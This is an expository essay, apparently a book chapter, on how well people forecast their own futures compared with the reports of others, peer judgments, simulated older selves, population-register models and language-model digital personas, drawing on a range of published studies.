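| 50 women over 30 | 3 | 47 |

A doctor who predicted that all the younger women and none of the older ones would regret it would be wrong about 43 of the hundred, compared with 13 for a doctor who predicted that nobody would. Relative to that second prediction, predicting by age has a skill of 1 − 43/13, or about −2.3, even though more than three-quarters of the women with regrets were in the younger group.

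The risk of regret is higher at the youngest ages. Schmidt and colleagues found that 40.4% of women sterilized between 18 and 24 later asked about reversal. Whether this justifies waiting periods or minimum ages depends on how the harm of a regretted sterilization compares with the harm of refusing a woman who would not have regretted it. Nobody has measured the harm to women whom doctors turn away.

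## What makes self-forecasts more accurate

A nurse considering a job on an island could ask someone who already works there how much they enjoy living there, and use the answer as her own forecast. Psychologists call this surrogation, which means predicting your own reaction from the reports of people who have already had the experience. Because it doesn't rely on her imagination, it avoids impact bias and other errors that come from picturing an event wrongly. The drawback is that the other person may not be much like her.

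### Asking someone who has been there

Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) compared surrogation with imagination in two experiments. In one, described in Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), female students went on five-minute speed dates. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height, hometown and favorite movie. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy her own date and rated it afterwards. Women who had seen another woman's rating made errors 49% smaller than those who had seen the photograph and profile, a skill score of 0.49 with imagination as the baseline.

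In the other experiment, students wrote a story and predicted how they would feel if a peer who read it assigned them an unflattering personality type. Some read descriptions of the possible types, while others saw only how one student had felt after being assigned the unflattering one. Seeing that student's report reduced the prediction error by 63%.

The speed-dating result comes from only 25 women. The rating may also have helped by showing them what a typical score is. If most speed dates score around 70, a woman who sees a 75 will guess near that and usually be close, but she can't learn from a photograph how people use the scale. Telling her the average score for all speed dates might have worked nearly as well. Seeing the rating could also have influenced how much she enjoyed the date, or at least the number she gave it.

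Whether surrogation works depends on how much people differ and how accurately they imagine their own reactions. Suppose people's enjoyment of the island job has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100. One randomly chosen colleague's rating would typically miss the nurse's own by 15 × √2, or about 21 points, because both differ from the average. (The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.) The average rating of n colleagues would miss by 15 × √(1 + 1/n), which is about 17 points for three colleagues and never falls below 15. If the nurse's own forecasts typically miss by 25 points, even one colleague's rating would be more accurate. If they miss by 18, she would need to average at least three colleagues' ratings to do better. If they miss by 14, her own forecasts would be more accurate than the average of any number of colleagues.

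Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes the researchers making the same point in general terms and adding that nobody knows which situation is more typical of everyday life. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, found that using several people's opinions could improve forecasts of one's own enjoyment even for music and short films, where one might expect tastes to differ a lot. In their model, the gain depends on how closely the crowd's preferences match the person's own, how diverse the crowd is, and how sharply people's tastes distinguish between items.

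### Why people prefer their own guess

Few people want to use the method. In the speed-dating experiment, 84% of the women thought a photograph and profile would give them a more accurate forecast of a date with a different man. According to the extracts in Bownds, participants kept this belief even after their own imagined forecasts had proved inaccurate. The researchers found the same reluctance in Korea, according to a National Science Foundation grant summary.

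In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) identify three beliefs about what helps people predict whether they will like something. People think a description of the thing is more useful than someone else's reaction to it, that a friend's reaction is more useful than a stranger's, and that a friend's advice about what they will like is more useful than the friend's own reaction. All three beliefs are sensible, but people rely on them too much. In some of the tests, a stranger's reaction was as useful as a friend's.

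A friend's rating is a better predictor than a stranger's only if friends tend to differ from the average in the same direction. If the nurse's differences from the average and her friend's correlate at 0.3, the friend's rating will typically miss by about 18 points, compared with 21 for a stranger's. A small experiment could easily fail to detect this improvement.

Gilbert himself has been reluctant to rely on other people's reports. He told Time that only someone who had been married to a person could really help predict what marriage to that person would be like, then objected that his first wife couldn't have predicted his current wife's experience, because he had changed. He laughed and said he was almost certainly falling for the bias he studied. But his objection was reasonable, because a report about a person or place is useful only while that person or place stays roughly the same.

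### Forecasts by friends, roommates and strangers

Another remedy is to let someone else make the forecast. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students to predict whether they and their peers would do various admirable things, then compared the predictions with what students did. The table shows the figures from Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013).

| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | Actual |
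|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

In the voting study, at least 32% of the students who said they would vote did not. Fellow students who had read a few facts about each person, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted more accurately who would vote.

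Dunning argues that people understand how circumstances affect others but attribute their own conduct to character and intention. In one experiment, students imagined seeing someone spill a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group, but the actual shares were 50% and 23%. The students overestimated other people's helpfulness too, but they were nearly right about how much being in a group reduces it.

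These comparisons concern averages. Peers are no better than the people themselves at predicting which individuals will vote. In one of Dunning's voting studies, people's forecasts for themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.51, and forecasts by peers who knew five facts about them correlated at 0.48. Helzer's *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* similarly reports that the two kinds of forecast correlate equally with later outcomes, and that peers do better because they are less overoptimistic. Students predicting their own exam results gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for, but they relied on past results when predicting other people's. The nurse could correct for this without consulting anyone by starting from what she saved last year when she predicts how much she will save on the island.

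Friends who know a person well can also make better predictions than the person does. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997) describes research by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross on 74 students who were dating someone. The students, their roommates and their parents predicted whether the relationship would last, and the researchers checked after six months and again a year later. The students were the most optimistic and least accurate, and the roommates were the most accurate. But the students had the best information, even though they used it poorly in their predictions: their ratings of the relationship's quality were a better guide to whether it would survive the year than their parents' or roommates' ratings. This resembles the finding that Americans' current life satisfaction was a better guide to their later satisfaction than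 their own forecasts were.

People have no clear advantage over their friends and relatives in judging their own everyday behavior. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl asked 80 students how much they did things such as singing, arguing and talking on the phone compared with the average person, and asked the students' friends and relatives to rate them too. The students then carried a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes for four days. Averaged over 20 behaviors, the students' ratings and the other people's ratings each correlated with the recordings at 0.26. The ratings described typical behavior rather than forecasting change, but they show how accurate the knowledge behind such a forecast is.

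The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.38, so each contained information the other lacked. If those averages applied to a single behavior, combining the ratings would raise the correlation with the recordings to about 0.31. Asking a friend is therefore useful even if the friend knows no more than the person asking.

People are better than others at predicting things about themselves that only they can observe. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Simine Vazire argues that people are better judges of their own anxiety and optimism, while those who know them well are better judges of how funny or assertive they are. Vazire and Mehl also describe a study in which people predicted events in their own lives over six months more accurately than people close to them did. But the researchers learned what had happened by asking the same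 people, which favors self-forecasts. The nurse's friends may know better than she does whether she will join the island choir, but they have less information for predicting whether she will feel lonely there. They may do no better at predicting her values, since relatives guess patients' treatment wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

### When other people are a poor guide

Using other people's experience to improve a self-forecast fails when the forecaster is unlike them, perhaps because of unusual tastes or circumstances. A nurse who hates crowds and loves sailing may be right to ignore a colleague who misses nightclubs. Corrections for overoptimism have the same weakness. Dunning describes a study at a summer school on Mallorca in which children predicted how many sweets they would give away. British children and others from more individualist countries gave away far fewer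 than they had predicted, but Spanish children and others from more collectivist countries gave away about as many as they had predicted. Lowering every generous forecast because of the British children's results would make the Spanish children's forecasts less accurate.

The people available to ask may also be unrepresentative. Suppose ten nurses have taken the island job. Six stayed and rate it 8 out of 10, while four left and would rate it 3. A newcomer who asks everyone at the hospital will hear 8, but the average across all ten is 6, so she needs to also ask the nurses who left.

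When a forecaster asks someone else about an experience, the timing also matters. *Pleasure by Proxy* (Harvard Magazine, 2010) recommends asking someone who has just got off a cruise ship whether to take a cruise. Someone who took one ten years ago may report a theory about cruises instead of a memory, as former colostomy patients may have done when they rated their earlier life with a colostomy. Someone who boarded yesterday doesn't yet know how the second week feels.

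### Listing, recalling and trying

Other remedies are meant to improve the person's own forecast. She can try to counter what Wilson and Gilbert call focalism by listing what else will be happening in the weeks after an event before she predicts how she will feel. A similar exercise reduced the football fans' overestimates but did not remove them.

The exercise addresses only how much people expect to think about an event. Listing night shifts and birthday parties may remind the nurse that she won't spend all winter thinking about the dark, but it won't help her predict how readily she will come to terms with it. The exercise could even mislead someone facing a divorce, because many of the other events they list will be consequences of the divorce.

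People who think they have finished changing could try recalling how they changed in the past. Three-year-olds predict their future tastes better after thinking about their past ones, but the evidence for adults is less encouraging. In Quoidbach and colleagues' follow-up, people who both recalled past change and predicted future change still expected less change than they remembered. Memories of change are also unreliable, so a diary or an old questionnaire would be a safer starting point. Even an accurate record may only widen the range of futures someone considers, without changing their best guess.

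Records alone may not be enough to correct people's forecasts. In a study by Carrera and colleagues, gym members barely changed their forecasts until they were also told that members generally overestimate their visits. Even that removed only about a quarter of their error in judging their own present bias, assuming they were as present-biased as the researchers estimated members overall to be.

Trying an experience first is like surrogation, except that people rely on their own reactions instead of someone else's, so differences in taste no longer matter. The evidence that it helps is indirect. Experience seemed to help payday borrowers predict their own borrowing, but people who learned to bid well for one object repeated their mistake with another. A trial may therefore teach people little beyond the thing they tried. The nurse's trial should resemble the life she is considering, so she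 should work on the island in January instead of visiting in July. Even then, she would learn more in a month about the initial shock of the place than about life there once she was used to it.

Another exercise, a self-affirmation questionnaire, reduced errors in forecasts of feelings, according to the National Science Foundation summary, which gives no figure for the improvement. Researchers generally use such questionnaires to make people think about what they value in themselves.

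### Talking to a simulated older self

Some researchers have tried to make the future self easier to imagine. They usually measure future self-continuity, the degree of connection a person feels with a later self. In *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), people aged 18 to 30 describe their lives and their hopes for age 60, upload a photograph that software ages, and then chat with a language model playing them at 60. Before the chat, the model, GPT-3.5, generates fictional memories that fit the user's answers. For someone who hopes to teach biology in Boston, it plays a retired biology teacher and describes helping a struggling student pass.

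The researchers randomly assigned people to the full system, the questionnaire without the chat, a chat with a generic assistant, or neither. The analysis covered 344 people, who answered questions about continuity on a seven-point scale before and after.

| | Average change in continuity |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire and chat with older self | +0.42 |
| Questionnaire only | +0.22 |
| Chat with a generic assistant | +0.06 |
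| Neither | 0.00 |

About half the gain therefore came with the questionnaire alone. People who met their older selves also became less anxious, but their self-insight scores did not improve significantly more than other people's.

People can feel closer to a future self without predicting it more accurately, and the trial did not check any forecasts against later events. The older self gives users little new information, because the system builds it from their own hopes. The instructions to the model even describe the user at 60 as successful in the chosen career. The character does mention that life may turn out differently than expected, but it mostly repeats the user's own forecast in an encouraging tone. That could make the error worse for people who already expect too much improvement.

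One of the continuity questions asked people to forecast how similar they would be at 60 to how they were now, and similarity scores rose by 0.58 points after the conversation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the system may help combat the end-of-history illusion by showing users that their circumstances may change while their core identity stays the same. But if people already expect too little change in their personality and values, persuading them that their core identity will stay the same would reinforce that mistake.

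In a later, more lifelike version, *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 92 people to talk for about seven minutes with a neutral voice chatbot or a simulated older self, which used text, voice, or a talking avatar with their own aged face. All three older selves increased people's sense of continuity with their future selves more than the neutral chatbot did, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. Continuity rose more among people who found the conversation more persuasive (a correlation of 0.39), which is a reason for caution because an older self can be persuasive and wrong. The study measured continuity, emotions and the quality of the conversation, but not whether people became better at predicting themselves.

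Even the claim that people who expect to stay similar end up happier is doubtful. An earlier analysis of the MIDUS survey found that people who expected their traits to change less were more satisfied with their lives ten years later. *Does Perceived Similarity Between Present and Future Self Predict Well-Being?* (Weidmann, Alabdullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduced that result, but it disappeared when the analysis accounted separately for people's ratings of their present and future traits. People who already rate their energy or calm 9 out of 10 have little room to predict a rise, so their present and future ratings tend to be similar, and they tend to be satisfied anyway.

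Contact with a simulated older self may still make some forecasts come true by changing what people do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. If the nurse predicts that she will save a fifth of her pay, and a picture of her aged face prompts her to do it, her forecast will be right even though she didn't know herself any better when she made it.

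## How well machines predict the course of a life

*Future You* builds its older self from the user's hopes. Other researchers instead train models on records of thousands or millions of real lives. The nurse might hope that such a model could use what happened to people like her to predict whether she will still be on the island at thirty-seven.

These studies mostly work the same way. Researchers gather facts about people up to some date, along with an outcome from years later. They train a model on some of the people to predict the outcome from the facts, then test it on the rest. They have to test it on different people because a model that uses thousands of facts will pick up coincidences that hold only for the people it was trained on.

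R², a common skill score, compares a model's squared error with that of predicting the average outcome for everyone. A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average.

### Hundreds of researchers and a four-variable model

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age 9, and 2,121 families to learn from.

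The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about 10% smaller than if the researchers had predicted the average grade for every child. Across the six outcomes, the best entries only modestly outperformed a simple regression that used four variables picked by an expert.

Those six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, so in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the most promising one using one part of the data, and scored it on another.

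The median R² was 0.03, which makes the typical error about 1.5% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Noise in the answers can't explain scores this low, because if a questionnaire had a reliability of 0.75, a model that predicted everyone's true score exactly could still reach an R² of 0.75.

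Some outcomes were much more predictable, but a model with a single variable often predicted them almost as well.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of chosen model | R² with one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Cantrell and colleagues define skill as the difference between these two scores. Median skill was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. Skill was higher for height, where the single variable was the child's sex, but a two-variable model that added height at age 9 matched the complex one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other research in which predictions from a single variable, or from information about a neighborhood or district,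 were competitive with more complex ones.

Outcomes about parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers themselves. Adults' lives may be more settled, so a model might predict the nurse's future somewhat better than a nine-year-old's. Scores that combined several answers were also more predictable than single answers, probably because some of the noise averaged out.

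The study covers only one survey and one stretch of childhood, and the results so far use half of the families. The researchers used standard machine-learning methods and did not test language models or other recent methods. They also applied the same procedure to every outcome. A specialist could have tailored a model to each one, but for the five outcomes that also appeared in the Challenge, the researchers' models did about as well as the winning entries.

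### Why similar children turned out differently

Poor scores don't prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that such a conclusion requires ruling out other explanations, such as too few people or missing information. A standard formula separates these two problems. If Y is the outcome, X is everything the data record about a person and f(X) is the model's prediction, the average squared error is

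E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E(Y | X) − f(X))²].

Suppose many children have identical records, but half get a grade average of 2 and half get a 3. The best single prediction for them is 2.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25. No model can do better with those records, so this error is called irreducible error. If a model predicts 2.7 instead, the average squared error rises to 0.29. The extra 0.04 is learning error, which data on more children or a better method could remove.

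Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out where the errors came from (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction.

Some of the errors came from events after the data ended. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, then her father died and she later dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but during the term used to measure his grades he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

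In other cases, the relevant facts existed by age 9, but the survey missed them or recorded them too crudely. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activity, but an elderly neighbor looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better school. Her grade average was 0.71 points higher than predicted. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the four options. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, while the prediction was 2.71.

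Learning error was probably large too. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be more combinations than atoms in the universe, but the models had only about two thousand families to learn from.

The interviews can't show how much each source contributed. The lead interviewers didn't know the children's grades or the model's predictions, but the families knew the outcomes and may have chosen causes that fit them. Many children who lose a parent stay in school, for example, so a parent's death may not explain why a child dropped out. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because what mattered differed from family to family.

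These cases suggest where people might predict their own lives better than a model can. Hennessey knew how bad things were with her mother, and Lola's family knew who was looking after her. But Bella could not have known at nine that her father would die.

### Models trained on whole populations

Data on more people can reduce learning error, and some countries keep records on everyone. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers covering about six million people. The model treats a life as a text in which each job, salary, address or diagnosis is a sentence, and learns which events tend to occur together.

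The researchers used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the alternatives they tried. It could also infer something from people's records about how they answered four questions on extraversion, such as whether they felt cheerful on most days. The study did not test whether it could predict how people would change.

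*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes a model that generates possible future events instead of predicting a single outcome. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned the records of 6.9 million people into text and used the text to predict who would move house. Models that accounted for the order of events did better than simpler ones.

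In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer people because they started with a language model that already contained general knowledge about jobs, families and illness. They trained it further on about 65,000 members of a German household survey. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. Its lead was larger when it also had to predict the person's age at the event. It got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

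This is progress, but predicting the next event can be easy. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end. Liu and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict when a particular kind of event would happen, given that it would. Its predictions were off by 4.2 years on average. That might be accurate enough for a pension planner, but the nurse wants to know whether she will leave before her ten-year contract ends.

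### Predicting who will have a child

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch competition that compared a small survey with large official registers. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The survey asked about health, personality, relationships and whether people expected to have children, but it had known outcomes for only 987 people to train models on. Some teams also used official records on about four million people, which covered their income, work, housing, education, family, neighbors and colleagues.

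The table compares the best models with some simple ones. All but the last row use the survey.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of predicted births that happened | Share of actual births predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 39% | 18% | 0.01 |
| Whether the person hoped for a child within three years | 66% | 58% | 0.26 |
| Whether and when the person expected a child, in nine categories | 76% | 55% | 0.38 |
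| Best survey model | 91% | 66% | 0.53 |
| Best register model | 55% | 64% | 0.35 |

The competition's official score, F1, combines the first two columns of figures into a number between 0 and 1. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Part of the gap arose because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of the population in the registers. After the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But when they tested both models on the same survey participants, the survey model had a lower average squared error (0.09 versus 0.12), and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

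Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their own plans. Without those questions, the best model's F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and another leading model's fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Predictions based only on people's answers about whether and when they expected a child scored 0.64, about the same as the best model without the questions about plans. Only 38% of the competition's survey models did better than those answers alone.

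More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap, since the register model improved very little after training on about 100,000 people. More elaborate methods didn't help either. One team trained a model similar to life2vec, and another used a language model, following the method in *The Book of Life approach* (2025), which turns a person's records into a written biography. Both scored 0.57. The language model was a small one from 2024 that could process only about three pages of text per person, and most of its accuracy came from a conventional model's prediction that the team had included in the text. A stronger language model with longer biographies might do better, but it would still have to infer from tax and housing records what respondents reported directly in the survey.

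### What a stated intention adds

The Dutch results are good evidence that self-forecasts can contain information that even very detailed records lack. Tax returns, for example, don't show that a couple has been talking about having a baby. Sivak and colleagues suggest that people's intentions sum up many things that are hard to observe, such as what they expect to gain and lose by having a child.

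The result makes self-forecasts look slightly better than they are, because one of the nine categories was for people already expecting a baby. They were reporting a pregnancy rather than predicting what they would want or do, and the registers in the competition included no medical treatment records that might have revealed it. The study doesn't report how much of the answers' accuracy came from this group.

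Models also made better predictions by adjusting people's answers than by taking them at face value. About a third of those who hoped for a child within three years did not have one. People who hoped for a child within one or two years were more likely to have one than those who said three, and a model could learn this and correct for it. Adding other facts from the survey improved the predictions further. In a separate test, adding the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, so the records also contained useful information that people's answers did not.

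This advantage may not extend to other kinds of self-forecast. Having a child is partly a decision, so people can act on a plan to have one, but they can't decide in the same way to be satisfied with their lives in ten years. Americans' forecasts of their own satisfaction were worse predictors of who would later be satisfied than their satisfaction ratings at the time of the forecast. The nurse's intention to leave the island after three years may therefore be more informative than her forecast of how happy she will be there.

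Even a person who never changed her mind could not predict a birth with certainty. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone with a partner acted consistently on a fixed intention, and only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception could upset their plans. A model given their intentions, ages and partnership status reached an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. Real people's answers scored 0.64, so biological chance probably explains less than half of their shortfall from a perfect score of 1. The rest could come from people who changed their minds, and so were wrong about what they would want, but also from people who separated, put off trying or had a partner who didn't want a child.

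## Whether machines predict a person's future preferences better than the person does

The Dutch models predicted births better when they included people's own plans. A language model can use much more of what someone says about herself, such as a two-hour interview or years of survey answers. Researchers use such material to build digital personas that answer questions as a particular person would. The nurse could build one from her diary and ask it what she will want at thirty-seven.

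Studies of digital personas test three abilities: predicting a person's answer today, predicting her later answer, and predicting how her answer will change. A model can do well at the first two without predicting any change. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 of them give the same answer ten years later. A model that repeats everyone's present answer is right about 80 people but identifies none of the 20 who change. Another model predicts that 25 people will change, and 10 of them do. It is right about only 75 people overall, but the 25 it picked are three times as likely to change as the rest.

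A model that predicts changes in a person's preferences well may still do no better than the person. To find out, researchers need to collect both forecasts at the same time and compare them with the person's later preferences.

### Filling in today's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital personas of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person spoke with an AI voice interviewer for two hours and completed surveys and behavioral experiments. Language models then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The table shows how often the predictions matched the person's own answers, using results the researchers updated in November 2026.

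| Basis of the answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The last row is the persistence baseline over two weeks. Relative to that baseline, the best model's skill is 1 − 24.8/20.5, or about −0.21. The comparison is harsh because the models had not seen the person's own answer to the question. But it means that a person can better predict what she will say in two weeks by answering the question now than by asking her persona.

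A model could in principle do better than 79.5%. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two different days will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

Interviews and surveys also helped the models predict how people described their own personalities, but not what they chose in economic games played for real money.

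With less information about each person, models do much worse. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 14 models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as their age, education and position. The models returned a probability for every possible answer to 68 questions about work. All 14 predicted individuals' answers less accurately than a forecast based only on how often other employees chose each answer. This was partly because the facts had little predictive value, since a regression that used them improved on that forecast by only 1.0%.

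The same researchers tested whether newer conversational models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reproduced the whole sample's answers better than older ones. The newest release did clearly worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly better in none. The researchers had set the models to do little or no reasoning, which may have hurt their performance.

How much a language model can infer from a short description also depends on the question. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) estimates how many people's data a conventional model would need to match a language model's accuracy. The answer was about 20 people for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership.

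A model can also have a low average error without capturing how individuals differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their writing. Many of the models predicted nearly the same answers for everyone, which works well only for people with typical personalities. GPT-4, now an old model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

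A persona that matches someone's present answers may still react to new circumstances differently than she would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked people to estimate how five experimental changes, such as making green energy the default option, had affected real participants and their personas. The estimates were more accurate for the real participants, which suggests that the personas reacted in less humanlike ways. This matters for long-range forecasts because the nurse at thirty-seven will react to events that have not happened yet.

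### Predicting an answer years later

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. They built personas from people's answers from before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 onwards, sampling 500 people for each of two tasks. In the main task, the personas used people's answers to one-off surveys to predict their answers to the panel's regular questions about topics such as health, work, politics and personality. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

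With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 answered exactly right 47.8% of the time. The best persona, which used Gemini, was right 53.6% of the time, so its skill relative to the uninformed model was 1 − 46.4/52.2, or about 0.11. Most of that gain came from basic facts such as age and household type, which brought Gemini to 51.5%. Adding people's survey histories raised its accuracy by about two more points.

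The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike, and on people who give common answers. They came closer to the overall distribution of answers on politics, values and religion than on personality and leisure. This is useful to a survey company that wants to know what a population thinks, but not to someone with unusual tastes who wants to know her own future preferences.

The study did not test whether the personas could predict changes in a person's answers, because the main task did not give them the person's earlier answers to the regular questions. Jia and colleagues also did not compare the personas' predictions with people's own forecasts. If the nurse had been in the panel, her 2022 answer might have predicted her 2023 answer better than any of the personas.

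Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, had 35 language models predict people's survey answers in 2019 from the answers the same people gave in 2011 and before. The data came from *Americans' Changing Lives*, a study that has questioned the same adults six times since 1986. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time.

How good the model's 35% error rate is depends on how often people repeated their previous answer. If 60% of the answers were the same in 2019 as in 2011, the model's skill relative to persistence would be 1 − 35/40, or about 0.13. If 70% were the same, it would be 1 − 35/30, or about −0.17, and predicting that everyone would repeat their 2011 answer would have been more accurate than using the model.

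Larger models predicted better, but accuracy improved slowly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power for training, and that accuracy would never exceed 77% if present trends continued. These estimates apply to base models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are trained only to continue text. Ziems and colleagues don't expect training compute alone to determine how well reasoning models simulate people, so the estimates may be too pessimistic about today's strongest models.

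### Predicting who will change

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test of whether a language model can predict changes in individuals. The researchers asked American adults five questions about their finances and the economy in late September, late October and late November 2026. Of the 1,999 people who started, 1,034 answered every question in all three surveys. The researchers preregistered their main analysis.

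The ConsumerSim system gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a description of a household and two undated summaries of economic conditions and news, one more recent than the other. The model rates which summary looks better for that household and by how much. A fixed rule then converts this rating into a probability that the person will change her answer. The base probability is 30% for a large shift and about 2% for a small one.

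Between the second and third surveys, Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell. ConsumerSim correctly predicted the direction of divergence between groups in 13 of 14 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans and shareholders with everyone else. It exaggerated some differences. Democrats' confidence rose by 11 points relative to Republicans', but ConsumerSim predicted 18.

Predicting individuals was much harder. The table compares forecasts of how each person's confidence would change over the eight weeks. The middle column gives the typical error, in points on the confidence index. The last column shows how well each forecast identified who would change among people who started at the same level, where 0 is no better than chance.

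| Forecast | Error | Correlation with change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.10 | |
| ConsumerSim | 27.72 | 0.089 |
| ConsumerSim with psychological traits | 28.14 | 0.040 |
| Everyone moves towards the average | 25.14 | |
| Regression on demographics and finances | 25.43 | 0.034 |
| Regression with psychological traits | 24.93 | 0.168 |

ConsumerSim's error was about 5% smaller than the persistence baseline's, but because survey answers are noisy, a forecast can beat persistence by that much without any information about who will really change. People who give unusually high answers in one survey are often having a good day, so their next answers tend to be lower even if nothing about them has changed. Suppose the answers have the same average and standard deviation, σ, in both surveys, and correlate at ρ. The average squared error is then 2σ²(1 − ρ) for persistence and σ²(1 − ρ²) for the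 best forecast that moves everyone towards the average, which is (1 + ρ)/2 times as large. If ρ is 0.75, moving everyone towards the average makes the root-mean-square error about 6% smaller.

In the panel, the forecast that moved everyone towards the average had a 14% smaller error than persistence. This comparison is unfair to ConsumerSim, because the researchers fitted that forecast and both regressions to how other people in the same panel had changed, which nobody would have known in September. Still, a forecaster could have learned from older surveys roughly how far extreme answers tend to move back towards the average.

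The correlation of 0.089 is better evidence, because it compares people who started at the same level. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was higher than 999 of the 1,000 correlations the researchers got by shuffling the predictions among people with similar starting confidence. But among people with the same starting confidence, ConsumerSim's predictions account for less than 1% of the variation in how much their confidence changed. The correlation was close to zero in the quiet month before the election and among people who followed economic news less than once a week.

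A simple regression did better once it included traits such as optimism and satisfaction with one's finances, but adding the same traits to ConsumerSim made its predictions worse. The participants' answers therefore contained more information about how they would change than the language model extracted, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's outcomes.

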